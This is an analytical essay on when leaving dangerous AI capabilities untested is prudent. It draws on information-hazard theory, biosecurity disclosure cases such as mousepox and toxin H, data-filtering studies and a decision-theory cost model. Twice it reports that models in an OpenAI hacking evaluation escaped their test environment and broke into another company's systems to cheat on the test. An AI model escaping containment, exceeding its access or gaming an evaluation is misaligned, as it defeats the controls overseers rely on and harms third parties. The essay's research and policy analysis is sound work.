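# Leaving dangerous AI capabilities unstudied: when it is a precaution and when it hides a risk

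## What it means to leave a dangerous capability unstudied

Some AI capabilities are useful both to honest people and to people who want to do great harm. A model that helps a laboratory troubleshoot a vaccine experiment may give much the same help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Developers, researchers and governments sometimes decide not to find out whether a system has such a capability, or how strong it is. That decision can be a sensible precaution, but it can also leave the public exposed to a danger that nobody has measured. Outsiders often cannot tell which has happened.

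Suppose a developer has just finished training a new model. Each of its earlier models was better at biology than the one before, and the staff suspect that this one could be of real help to a would-be bioterrorist. Testing it would take time and specialists and produce documents useful to an attacker, and a bad result would probably delay the launch. If the developer skips the tests, it can either shelve the model, which gives up any medical benefits but exposes nobody to the risk, or launch it and expose everybody to a risk it chose not to measure.

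In June 2025, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its coming models to reach "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices with basic training to create biological or chemical threats. It chose to keep testing the models and to build safeguards before it knew whether they had reached that level, while conceding that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how a person would use a model to produce a weapon. A month earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its previous models, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them (*Activating ASL-3 protections*). Neither company had a firm answer about its models' capabilities, but both had investigated the question and said they would continue to do so.

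### The basic terms

A dual-use capability is something an AI system can do that helps people both do legitimate work and cause serious harm. Non-investigation is a decision not to find out whether a system has a dangerous capability, or how strong that capability is. This leaves unstudied risk, which is the part of a system's possible harm that nobody has adequately tested or analyzed.

That definition depends on what counts as "adequate". A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, and its result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the most the system can do through prompting, tools or further training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, describe cases in which outside teams reportedly added supporting software to a model and got stronger hacking performance than pre-release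 tests had measured. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement on what safety researchers should work on, concludes that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. A developer can therefore put little effort into elicitation and truthfully report that it tested the system, while most of the risk remains unstudied.

A good score on a biology exam also reveals little about danger on its own. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, argues that an evaluation should measure how much closer a capability moves a particular actor to a specified harmful outcome. This difference is usually called uplift, meaning how much better a person performs a task with an AI system than with a stated baseline, such as internet search. An uplift study measures it by giving some people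 the system and others only the baseline. The results depend heavily on the task. In one study that the guide cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. But in a trial where 153 participants did hands-on laboratory work, AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. Researchers mostly run such studies on proxy tasks, which are harmless but resemble the dangerous one.

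The last term is the open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. If a company runs a model on its own servers and discovers a problem after launch, it can add filters or switch the model off. It cannot do either to copies that other people have downloaded. If a developer skips testing before an open-weight release, later tests can still reveal a dangerous capability, but the developer can no longer recall the model.

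### Five places to stop

Someone can stop an investigation of a capability at any of several steps, although people talk about "not studying" it as if that were one decision.

1. Asking the question. Nobody at the developer sits down to work out who might misuse the model, and for what. Often there is no decision to point to, because nobody made one.
2. Testing the system that exists. The staff have the worry but do not run the evaluation, or run it with little elicitation.
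3. Building something more dangerous in order to test it. They test the model as it stands but refuse to train a more harmful version to see how bad things could get.
4. Recording the result. They see what the model can do and write down little or nothing.
5. Sharing it. A full record exists, and some or all of the people outside never see it.

Testing and building are harder to separate than the list suggests. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as being in the shared interest of competitors, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to just testing for them, could be sensitive to share. Elicitation, however, can involve both testing and building. As the 2026 successor to that paper notes, some testers already work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which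 have not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and some make small changes to the model's internal weights. These versions differ only modestly from the product, and they imitate what a determined attacker would do to it. A tester who goes on to train the model on hazardous material has made a system that did not exist before. Whether that is reckless depends partly on how the model will be released. If the weights are going to be public, anyone with the data can do the same training, and a tester who declines to try it has measured only what the model can do for people who don't modify it.

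Recording an evaluation carries a risk of its own. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that detailed transcripts can contain hazardous information about pathogens, test methods or weak points in the safeguards, and that outside evaluators could misuse or leak them. It proposes redacting what is not central to the result, showing the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security, and requiring readers to sign non-disclosure agreements. These measures keep the record but limit who can see it or what they see. Keeping no record prevents leaks more thoroughly, but when staff leave, the developer loses what they knew about the results, and the people who test the next model have nothing to compare it with.

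Not publishing a result is therefore very different from not looking for one. A developer that studies a capability and keeps the results secret can still delay the launch, strengthen its safeguards or warn a government, and an inspector can later ask for the results. A developer that never looked has no findings to prompt these steps and none to show an inspector. Not looking does have one advantage, since a thief can steal secret results but not results that nobody produced. Outsiders see no published result in either case. Bengio and colleagues report that in biology and chemistry, thorough studies of how AI affects weapons development are rare, and that developers publish evaluation results in varying detail or withhold them entirely. A reader who finds nothing on a given danger therefore cannot tell whether nobody studied it or a developer withheld the results. Even a statement such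 as "We have no evidence that the model can do this" does not help much, because it is true both of a company that searched hard and found nothing and of one that never searched.

### Why people stop

The reasons that people give for stopping, or that others suspect, are these:

- Fear of spreading knowledge. A true finding can help someone cause harm, which is what writers on the subject call an information hazard.
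- Danger of the study itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.
- Legal limits. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or publish the results, risk inadvertently violating national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Governments also classify much of the relevant data.
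- Cost, including the cost of people. OpenAI found that most experts at breaking AI safeguards know little about biological threats and that most biologists have little experience of breaking safeguards, so it had to pair them up.
- Fear of liability. A company that has found a danger may have to answer for what it did next.
- Commercial secrecy, which has nothing to do with safety at all.

These reasons justify stopping at different points. Fear of spreading knowledge is mainly a reason to restrict the report, and only sometimes a reason not to run the test. The danger of the study itself weighs most heavily against building a more dangerous system. Cost explains why someone would skip an evaluation, but hardly explains why they would withhold the results of one they ran. So if a developer cites the risk of informing attackers but never ran the test, that risk doesn't fully explain its decision,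 and it is fair to ask what other reasons it had.

Usually, though, outsiders do not get an explanation to check. For example, several companies say they remove hazardous material from the text on which they train their models, but according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), none has given precise details of what it removed, by what method, how much, or how it checked that the removal worked. Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and worked on that study, told Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, that companies keep quiet about training data because of competition and worries about copyright. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said. Public research on the question is also rare, because it is expensive and slow. Biderman is describing the companies' motives as an outsider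 with a stake in openness, and a company could reply that describing its filter precisely would help people get around it. Both explanations could be true of the same company, and outsiders cannot tell from its silence which ones apply.

### An ignorant model and ignorant makers

*Deep Ignorance* helps to distinguish a model's ignorance from that of its developers, which the title could lead readers to confuse. The model is ignorant in the sense that it cannot supply certain facts, and the researchers made it so by being thoroughly informed themselves.

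In a study that EleutherAI carried out with the UK AI Security Institute and published in August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether keeping hazardous material out of an open-weight model's training data could make the model safer. They began with 24,453 documents that served as a harmless proxy for knowledge about biological threats. They used a language model to extract key terms from these documents, then searched the whole training set for texts containing at least two of them. Their strong filter removed every text the search found, a little over 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A gentler filter, used in the final phase of training, had a second program check whether each of these texts was really about the target subject, and kept those that were not. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the filtering, and compared them.

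The filtered models did far worse on questions about the proxy material, scoring no better than chance in one format, and the team saw no loss in general knowledge. The more important test was whether retraining could restore the missing knowledge. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge a model already has, usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been filtered out.

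The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer if they were given one, so a search tool undoes part of the protection. Adding a method that disrupts the model's processing of such text helped, but no combination of defences withstood retraining together with supplied passages. The evidence is also limited because the models were small and the multiple-choice questions tested harmless proxy knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on what a better attacker could extract.

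Later work suggests that attackers can undo this protection at some expense. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that filtering moderately weakened specialised biological models, and that retraining on the removed data restored the lost performance for about 80 dollars of computing time. They estimate that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars if the attacker already has suitable text, which may be the hard part. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made lost knowledge harder to restore by pushing a model away from a subject during training as well as filtering the subject out. In a test that used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material, a one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much retraining material to catch up as it did after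 filtering alone.

At every stage, the makers of these models had to learn more about the danger than they would have otherwise. They had to define what counted as hazardous, find it among hundreds of millions of documents, check that the model lacked it, and then try hard to put it back. O'Brien and colleagues also thought that training a model on false biology would deepen its ignorance, but the false documents often raised its scores. A developer that used this method without testing the result would have believed its model was safer than it was. The team released their code and models but withheld the dataset of filtered training text "in an abundance of caution". They limited what they shared after studying the danger, so they could say what they were withholding.

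The developer with the untested biology model cannot say that, and never will if it doesn't test the model. It may still be right not to test. But this leaves people safer only if testing would do more harm than people could prevent by knowing the result, and the developer needs good grounds for believing this before it knows the result.

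## Information hazards: when true knowledge does harm

Accidents aside, a capability test does harm through what people learn from it. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave this danger its usual name and defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set out to catalogue such risks and deliberately did not estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowing. So a developer that correctly calls a test result an information hazard has not yet shown that it should keep the result secret, let alone that it should not run the test.

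The words "might spread" mean that a result can be hazardous before anyone publishes it. Bostrom gives the example of military research. If a country develops a new weapon, enemy spies can steal the knowledge behind it, and the country may face that weapon in the next war. He adds that leaks may speed up as the leader pulls further ahead, so a country that is already much stronger than its rivals may gain no lasting advantage from more research. An AI developer's secret test results carry a similar but smaller risk.

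### Six ways information can do harm

Bostrom lists six "modes" by which information can do harm as it passes from one person to another. The table gives an invented AI example of each and adds a distinction he does not draw, between risks that begin when someone runs a study and risks that arise only when the information reaches other people.

| Mode | What does the harm | AI example | Is running the study enough? |
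|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details that an attacker can use | A test transcript in which a model gives workable instructions for an attack | Yes, if someone leaks or steals the transcript |
| Idea | A general approach, or proof that something is possible, without the details | The discovery that two ordinary models together can do what neither can do alone | Yes, because staff remember it and may pass it on |
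| Attention | Notice drawn to something already known | A developer announces which type of attack worries it most | Only if outsiders find out what the study is about |
| Template | A way of working that others copy | A small company copies a large one's practice of training harmful test models, but not its security | No, others have to see the practice |
| Signalling | What an action reveals about the person or group behind it | A company hires weapons experts to test its next model, and rivals conclude that the model is powerful | Yes, if outsiders notice the hiring, even if the results stay secret |
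| Evocation | A vivid presentation that stirs people in a way dry prose would not | A dramatic video of a simulated attack inspires someone who would have ignored a table of scores | No, someone has to present it |

A developer that runs a study and says nothing about it avoids evocation hazard and most template and attention hazard, but it still faces data and idea hazards. Skipping the study avoids those too, but only until someone else does the same work.

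Attention hazard is easy to underrate because the information may have been in print for years. Bostrom explains that an attacker has countless ways to do harm and must work out which are worth pursuing. If defenders talk mainly about one of them, they shorten his search, especially if they have correctly identified their own worst weakness. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in Geneva, Japan took this as a sign that they thought the weapons useful, and began its own programme. Much later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start one. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but evidently a warning can give someone the idea without any technical detail.

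Secrecy can also draw attention, because an enemy who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable and put more effort into it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Publicly declaring a capability too dangerous to test for is therefore an odd precaution, because it tells attackers where to look and the developer learns nothing that would help it defend against them.

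Bostrom also describes how signalling can harm the public by preventing research. Serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, because working on it would make them look like cranks. Important risks then go unstudied, or the most able people study them in roundabout ways that look respectable. But he warns that even thinking about a risk is not entirely safe, since someone who has a good idea will be tempted to share it. He still likes to believe that investigating most risks tends, on balance, to reduce them. He offers no evidence for this, which would be hard to collect.

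### Why one scale from openness to secrecy is not enough

Lewis and colleagues reject the common practice of placing a hazardous finding on a scale from openness to secrecy. Most biological knowledge helps both defenders and attackers to some degree. Even an account of how a common medicine works could help someone make a germ that resists it. Most findings also build on others that are already public. And a rogue state may be able to do harm with a fact that a lone terrorist couldn't use, so nobody can tell how secret a fact should be by examining it alone.

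Their alternative comes down to four questions.

- What does the information add? A highly hazardous finding has to give someone a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available.
- Who could work it out for themselves? Keeping a fact from people who will soon discover it achieves little.
- Who could use it? Perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is of practical use only to something like a state, while one person could exploit a flaw in banking software.
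- Is it the hardest missing piece? Many attacks require several pieces of knowledge, and the piece that is hardest to find does the most damage when it gets out. It need not be an experimental result. It may be tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists pick up at the bench and seldom write down.

Lewis and colleagues note that information is especially hazardous if it can substitute for something an attacker lacks, and an AI model that coaches a beginner through laboratory work would substitute for training. Models from mid-2025 made no significant difference in the hands-on trial described earlier, so practical skill may have remained the hardest part for novices who used them.

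The questions about discovery and use can lead to opposite policies for the same fact. Suppose three governments have secret weapons programmes, each with a 90% chance of discovering the fact unaided. Publishing it informs, on average, only 0.3 programmes that would otherwise have missed it, while every defender gets to read it. Now suppose the potential misusers are a thousand amateurs, each with a 1% chance of finding the fact. Publishing it could inform 990 people who would otherwise have missed it. If one in a hundred of them could act on it, that would create about ten new attackers. These numbers are made up, but they show why Lewis and colleagues would share an easily discovered fact widely when the likely enemies are few and sophisticated, and would hesitate to publicize it when they are many and unskilled.

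The argument applies only to facts that are easy to discover. Publishing something that even a government programme would probably miss helps the government as well. The argument also depends on some of the amateurs being able to do the rest of the work. If none can, informing all 990 adds no danger. An AI company therefore has to consider each field separately. Someone who reads about a way around a model's safeguards may need only a keyboard to try it, so every unskilled reader adds to the danger. But a remark about one difficult step in making a weapon helps only people who can manage the other steps.

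Lewis and colleagues conclude that people should release information in whatever way helps defenders most relative to attackers, which may mean sharing it with only some people. They also want this decision made early, ideally before the research begins. A late, public dispute over whether to suppress a paper advertises its contents and shows attackers which methods the experts fear. It may also reward scientists who want notoriety or citations.

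### Mousepox

In 2001 Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Australia published an experiment that *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) calls the most widely cited example of dual-use research in the life sciences. They wanted to control mice as pests by infecting them with a virus that would make them infertile. They used mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and added a gene that affects the immune system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* reports that all ten mice in the experimental group died, as did over 60% of the mice that had already been vaccinated against mousepox. This raised the fear that a similar change might let smallpox overcome its own vaccine. The experiment could not show whether it would, since it involved a different virus in a different animal.

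Two committees had reviewed the proposal in advance. The researchers had told them the altered virus might suppress the immune system and kill the mice, but that this was unlikely because earlier test mice had been genetically resistant to mousepox. According to Jackson, neither committee raised any issue beyond routine containment. Their reviews covered what would happen if the virus escaped, but apparently not what other people could learn from the result.

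Once they had the result, Jackson and Ramshaw asked colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, whether to publish it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that none of them saw a reason to suppress it. The Australian government did not object either, since the work broke no treaty, but legal research can still produce findings that help an attacker.

There were better arguments for publishing. Lewis and colleagues report that the government was worried that other scientists might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing how dangerous the result could be. Jackson shared that worry. In *Killer virus sparks bioweapon fears*, a January 2001 news story reposted by GMWatch, he says he wanted to warn the public and make scientists more careful. Some experts also thought the paper had helped defenders by showing that a vaccine alone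 might not be enough and by prompting work on drugs against smallpox. Meanwhile, there were rumors that other researchers had got alarming results, thrown out their virus stocks and published nothing. If the rumors are true, nobody else learned from those results.

Critics replied that a recipe for altering a relative of smallpox could only endanger people. Others attacked the experiment itself. Müllbacher and Lobigs (2001) acknowledge in *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted* that scientists generally find it hard to predict how a modified virus will behave, but argue that this one's behavior was predictable. According to Lewis and colleagues, the objection was that the work should therefore never have been attempted. Jackson himself pointed out that four earlier papers had described a similar effect with a related virus.

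If the result was predictable, though, that supports both sides of the argument. A competent weapons programme could have read the same four papers and drawn the same conclusion, so publishing a fifth gave it little. But the Australian team could also have read them and issued its warning without making the virus. It is also easier to call a result predictable after seeing it. Müllbacher and Lobigs published their critique seven months after the experiment appeared, whereas the team and two committees had looked at the plan beforehand and had not expected the result. The experiment did add a measured result in vaccinated animals, which was useful to drug developers and presumably to anyone who wanted to defeat a vaccine.

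The publicity made matters worse. Ramshaw mentioned the forthcoming paper in a *New Scientist* interview on another subject, and the magazine timed an article to coincide with its publication. Jackson thought the article sensationalized the work. The Federation of American Scientists describes a wave of coverage that returned after the anthrax letters of October 2001. A spokesman for Porton Down, the British biodefence laboratory, said that telling scientists what their discoveries could do inevitably alerts unscrupulous people to the same possibilities. Most newspaper readers could not have worked out the danger themselves, though specialists who read the *Journal of Virology* perhaps could have. The Federation also records that the research agency eventually ended the project before it was complete, so the scientists never reached their original goal.

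Lewis and colleagues think a case like this should face a higher bar for disclosure than most, because the worst outcome, a release of vaccine-resistant smallpox, would threaten civilization. That seems right, but it doesn't prove the team should have stayed silent. The better time to act was earlier, when its reviewers could have asked what the team would do if the unlikely result occurred, and whether the existing papers already gave enough warning.

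### Botulinum toxin H

In 2013, scientists at California's public health department made the opposite choice. They reported that bacteria from a baby with botulism produced a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in more than 40 years, which they called type H. Existing antitoxins did not seem to work against it, so the researchers left its genetic sequence out of their papers, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its rule that authors must deposit such data in a public database. In *Redaction of sensitive data*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no earlier case in which life scientists had cut material from a publication for security reasons.

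Accounts soon differed on who had approved this. *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, a report by the infectious disease news service CIDRAP, relays the journal's statement that the authors had consulted several federal agencies and received approval to publish without the sequence. Korch (2014), an official at the US health department, denied this in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*. He wrote that officials had talked with one of the researchers but had not seen the manuscripts, approved or disapproved publication, or recommended withholding anything. The authors and editors apparently made the decision alone.

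Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose own influenza research had recently caused a bigger dispute, questioned the decision to publish a partial account. He asked the reporter Helen Branswell why the authors should rush when they could wait for an antitoxin. The journal's deputy editor answered that other scientists needed to know that the toxin existed. But that knowledge alone did not enable them to work on it. Pandora Report's *C. botulinium’s Deadliest Toxin* describes how several scientists and federal institutions asked for the sequence or the live bacteria and did not get them.

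Some laboratories eventually obtained the strain under the federal rules for dangerous organisms. In June 2015, CIDRAP reported that a team from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin had tested it in mice and in nerve cells. A licensed antitoxin completely blocked the toxin, which had been thought untreatable. The toxin's sequence looked like a hybrid of two known types, A and F, and the antitoxin against type A worked on it. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, guessed that the California team had used an older and less potent military antitoxin. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration had already released the sequence in December 2014, after hearing of the CDC's preliminary results.

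The California researchers were partly right, however. The toxin was unusually hard to treat, though the first tests had made it look impossible to treat. According to the 2018 review *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, existing antitoxins do neutralize it, but they are 20 to more than 500 times less efficient against it than against the standard types, depending on the product. *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA* (2016) found complete neutralization with antibodies against type A, and noted that even the original study had seen some protection at high doses.

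This case shows that secrecy can make a risk harder to assess even when people act in good faith. The researchers withheld the sequence because they believed that no antitoxin worked, but this made it harder for anyone to find out whether that was true. Paul Keim, a geneticist who had chaired the US government's biosecurity advisory board, complained that other scientists had to determine the sequence again. He praised the researchers for taking the danger seriously, but thought they should have shared the strain sooner and given the sequence to trusted laboratories in confidence. Lewis and colleagues agree that the caution probably slowed both risk assessment and work on treatments. Nobody has measured by how much, and the California department said there had been no immediate threat.

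The stakes were also lower than with mousepox. Lewis and colleagues regard toxin H as a possible terror weapon rather than a global danger, because toxins are hard to distribute widely and a small group would need considerable skill to turn a sequence into a weapon. By Lewis and colleagues' four questions, the toxin H researchers therefore had a fair reason not to publish the sequence openly, but a weak one for keeping it from other botulism laboratories.

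### Harmless now, dangerous later

Both disputes concerned information that people already considered dangerous. A harder problem is information that nobody can misuse at first, but that becomes dangerous once some technique gets cheap.

Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in an online essay about biological risks, give the smallpox genome as an example. When scientists put it on the internet, nobody had the technology to build such a virus from its genetic sequence. DNA synthesis later became cheap, which made the published sequence potentially useful for making a weapon. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026), experts had considered it infeasible to make viruses of the smallpox family from synthetic DNA until a Canadian team led by David Evans published a method in January 2018 for making horsepox, a related virus that does not infect humans.

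Experts disagreed about what the horsepox paper had added. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that it had lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox and that the claimed benefits did not justify this. A publisher's review committee, quoted in *Synthetic viruses* (2018), found that the paper used only known methods and contained no new information that would specifically enable someone to make smallpox. Both could be right, since each step may already have been in print while the proof that the steps work together was new. Bostrom's category of idea hazard covers this sort of proof, which a committee will tend to miss if it checks a paper one step at a time.

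Publishing the smallpox genome added almost nothing to the danger, given what anyone could do with it at the time. Lewis and colleagues advise also considering whether a technique needed for an attack is about to become much cheaper. But almost any fact might become dangerous with some future invention, so withholding information on that possibility alone would prevent nearly everything from being published. A useful forecast has to identify the missing technique and give some evidence that it is on the way. DNA synthesis would have been a good candidate once its price began to fall. When such a trend is visible, there is a case for waiting, because publication cannot be undone. Waiting also has a drawback, since people developing vaccines and diagnostic tests need the genome too.

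Open-weight models raise the same difficulty. A developer that tests one before release learns what people can do with it using today's tools and retraining methods, but copies will still be around when those methods improve. AI could also make already published papers more hazardous, just as DNA synthesis did with the genome. Some papers are harmless only because few people have the laboratory skills to follow them, and a future model might teach those skills. Only people who keep testing models would notice that this had happened.

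### Can the label excuse any secret?

Almost any truth can hurt somebody, and Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards is accordingly broad. It includes film spoilers, embarrassment, and the risk that a competitor learns a firm's trade secrets. He observes that, for a criminal in hiding, the risk that someone will tell the police where he is counts as an information hazard. A company that buries an alarming safety result could therefore truthfully call the result an information hazard, even if it were a hazard only to the company.

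The label "information hazard" is also hard to challenge. Crawford and colleagues complain that in the effective altruism community, where many people worry about catastrophic risks, someone who cries "Info hazard!" can end a discussion without giving reasons, because the reasons might be hazardous too. Gregory Lewis, the lead author of the 2018 paper, replied in the comments that information hazards are often not the main reason why people in biosecurity are discreet. He said that the field has powerful interests and political sensitivities, and that a clumsy newcomer can discredit a good idea or alienate the officials whose help it needs. He may well be right, but this rather strengthens the complaint, because listeners who assume that people are quiet to guard dangerous knowledge will overestimate the danger and won't question the diplomatic reasons.

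The best reply to the objection is to require more of anyone who uses the term. Following the principles of Lewis and colleagues, a person who calls something an information hazard should be able to name an actor who might misuse it, how they would use it, and what it would add to what they could already find or do. Someone who says only "These results are sensitive" has named none of these. Someone who says "A small group without state support could use these transcripts to get past a step that usually defeats such groups, and no textbook explains it" has named all three while giving away very little. A firm that is really protecting a trade secret will struggle to give all three details.

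A claim can meet this standard and still be mistaken. The California researchers could have named terrorists as the actor, poisoning as the use and the sequence of an untreatable toxin as the increment, and other laboratories would still have found that the toxin was treatable. But those laboratories knew what to test because the claim was specific. If even a rough public statement might create an attention hazard, the developer can give the details to a few trusted people and let them judge.

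The standard is hardest to apply to a test that nobody has run, because nobody can state the increment of an unknown result. Lewis and colleagues say that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating a danger tends to do more harm than overestimating it. They add that information which clarifies the hazard is therefore very valuable. A developer can follow both pieces of advice for an existing finding by withholding it for now while learning more about it. The two conflict for a test that the developer is still considering, because caution means not creating the result, and only the result would clarify the danger. The developer can still name the likely actor and use, and can guess at the increment from its earlier models. It should also be able to explain how an attacker would obtain a result it intended to keep secret.

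## When a decision-maker is better off not knowing

The standard answer in decision theory is to look before acting, provided that looking has no drawbacks of its own. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in a 1967 note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces the idea to earlier work by Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published a version in 1931. The result does not apply to dangerous AI capabilities as it stands. If it did, nobody could have a good reason not to test for one. Its assumptions are still a useful checklist, because at least one of them has to fail before ignorance becomes the better choice.

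### Good's theorem

Good considered one person who must choose among several acts without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. The person assigns each hypothesis a probability, and each act a utility (a number for how good the outcome would be) under each hypothesis. The person then picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the act's utilities weighted by the probabilities of the hypotheses. Before choosing, the person can make an observation, and making it doesn't lower any of the utilities. Good proved that observing first never lowers the person's expected utility, and raises it unless the same act would be best whatever the observation showed.

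Hosiasson's paper describes a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday. He can take his pictures only in fine weather. Suppose a friend offers him a free forecast. If he would travel whatever the forecast, he loses nothing by listening. If a forecast of rain would keep him at home, listening saves him some wasted trips. The forecast may be wrong, so he could still regret listening, but he can't expect to do worse on average.

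The proof turns this into an inequality. Let f(j, k) be the amount that act j contributes to expected utility through the cases in which the observation has result k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the expected utility of looking first, when the person can pick the best act for each result. The right side is the expected utility of not looking, when the person has to pick one act to cover every result. Someone who looks first could still pick that same act every time, so they do at least as well.

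Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, stress how much the word "free" excludes. Looking must not cost money, time or opportunities, and it must not affect any event on which the success of the acts depends. Good also assumed that people draw the correct conclusions from what they see. A test for a dangerous capability can break these assumptions in four ways:

- The result can leak, which gives attackers something they would not otherwise have had.
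- Gathering it can be dangerous, as when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment.
- Other people may react to it. A rival that learns how strong a model is may cut corners to catch up.
- The developer may misread it, most likely by treating a failure to find the capability as proof that the model lacks it.

These problems don't refute the theorem, but a developer facing them has to weigh the benefits of looking against the drawbacks, and the drawbacks can be greater.

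### Adding up one test

The developer with the untested biology model can add safeguards before launch, such as filters on dangerous requests, and must decide whether to test the model first. The table gives invented values for every quantity in a simple version of this decision. Harms and costs are in the same unit, such as millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model has the capability | 0.2 |
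| L | Harm to expect if it does and has no safeguards | 1000 |
| r | Share of that harm that safeguards prevent | 0.5 |
| S | Cost of the safeguards | 50 |
| q | Chance that a positive result leaks | to be varied |
| H | Harm done by such a leak | 2000 |
| a | Chance of an accident during the study | 0.001 |
| A | Harm done by an accident | 5000 |
| C | Cost of the study itself | 5 |

H is larger than L here because filters on a model don't stop people from using a leaked document. H should count only harm that would not have happened without the leak, minus any benefit from informing defenders. *Expected Value of Shared Information for Competing Agents* examines when someone gains by producing information that a competitor will also get, and finds that producing it is worth more to whichever of them has more resources. By that reasoning, H might be small for a software flaw that a well-funded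 company can fix in a day, even if every amateur hears about it.

Assume for now that the test is always right. A careless developer will launch without safeguards unless a test finds the capability. With chance p the test does find it, and the developer then spends S to prevent harm worth rL. Subtracting the expected costs of a leak, an accident and the study itself, the study is worth

p(rL − S) − pqH − aA − C

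The leak term includes p because only a positive result is worth stealing. With the values above, the study's net value is 90 − 400q − 5 − 5, or 80 − 400q, so the study is worth doing if q, the chance of a leak, is below 20%.

A careful developer will add the safeguards anyway. Finding the capability changes nothing for it, but a clean result lets it drop safeguards that it doesn't need, which saves S with chance 1 − p. The study is worth

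(1 − p)S − pqH − aA − C

which comes to 30 − 400q. It pays only if the chance of a leak is below 7.5%.

The lower figure is the right one for a developer that is trying to act well, because such a developer should add safeguards even if it never runs the test. The safeguards cost 50 and prevent prL, or 100, of harm on average, for a net gain of 50. This is the reasoning behind precautionary classification, which means treating a model as dangerous because nobody has ruled the danger out. The developer's expected loss is 200 if it launches without safeguards, 150 if it adds them without testing, and 120 + 400q if it tests first. If q is 10%, testing first has an expected loss of 160, which is better than launching without safeguards but worse than adding them without testing. Comparing the test only with the unprotected launch therefore overstates its value, because the developer could get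 the same benefit by adding safeguards without testing.

The 20% figure is still useful when a regulator is dealing with a company that will not pay for safeguards until somebody proves they are necessary. If that company does not test, it will probably launch without safeguards, so the regulator may be right to demand a test even when the risk of leaks is higher than a more careful company should accept.

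### What changes the answer

L and r do not appear in the careful developer's formula. Once the expected harm is large enough to justify safeguards without a test, the test's only benefit is to save unnecessary spending, so even greater expected harm does not make the test more valuable. The possibility of catastrophe is therefore a weaker argument for testing than it sounds, and may only be an argument for the safeguards.

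Without a test, safeguards are worth adding when prL is greater than S. With these values, that means when p, the chance that the capability exists, is above 10%. The table varies p, keeps the other values fixed, and compares testing with the better of the two choices available without a test.

| Chance of the capability | Better choice without a test | Test pays if the chance of a leak is below |
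|---|---|---|
| 2% | No safeguards | Never pays |
| 5% | No safeguards | 12.5% |
| 10% | Equally good | 17.5% |
| 20% | Safeguards | 7.5% |
| 50% | Safeguards | 1.5% |
| 90% | Safeguards | Never pays |

Testing is most useful to a developer that is torn between the two choices. A developer that is already nearly sure either way would risk a leak for a result that probably won't change its mind. The more likely the capability is to exist, the more likely a test is to come back positive and lead to a damaging leak.

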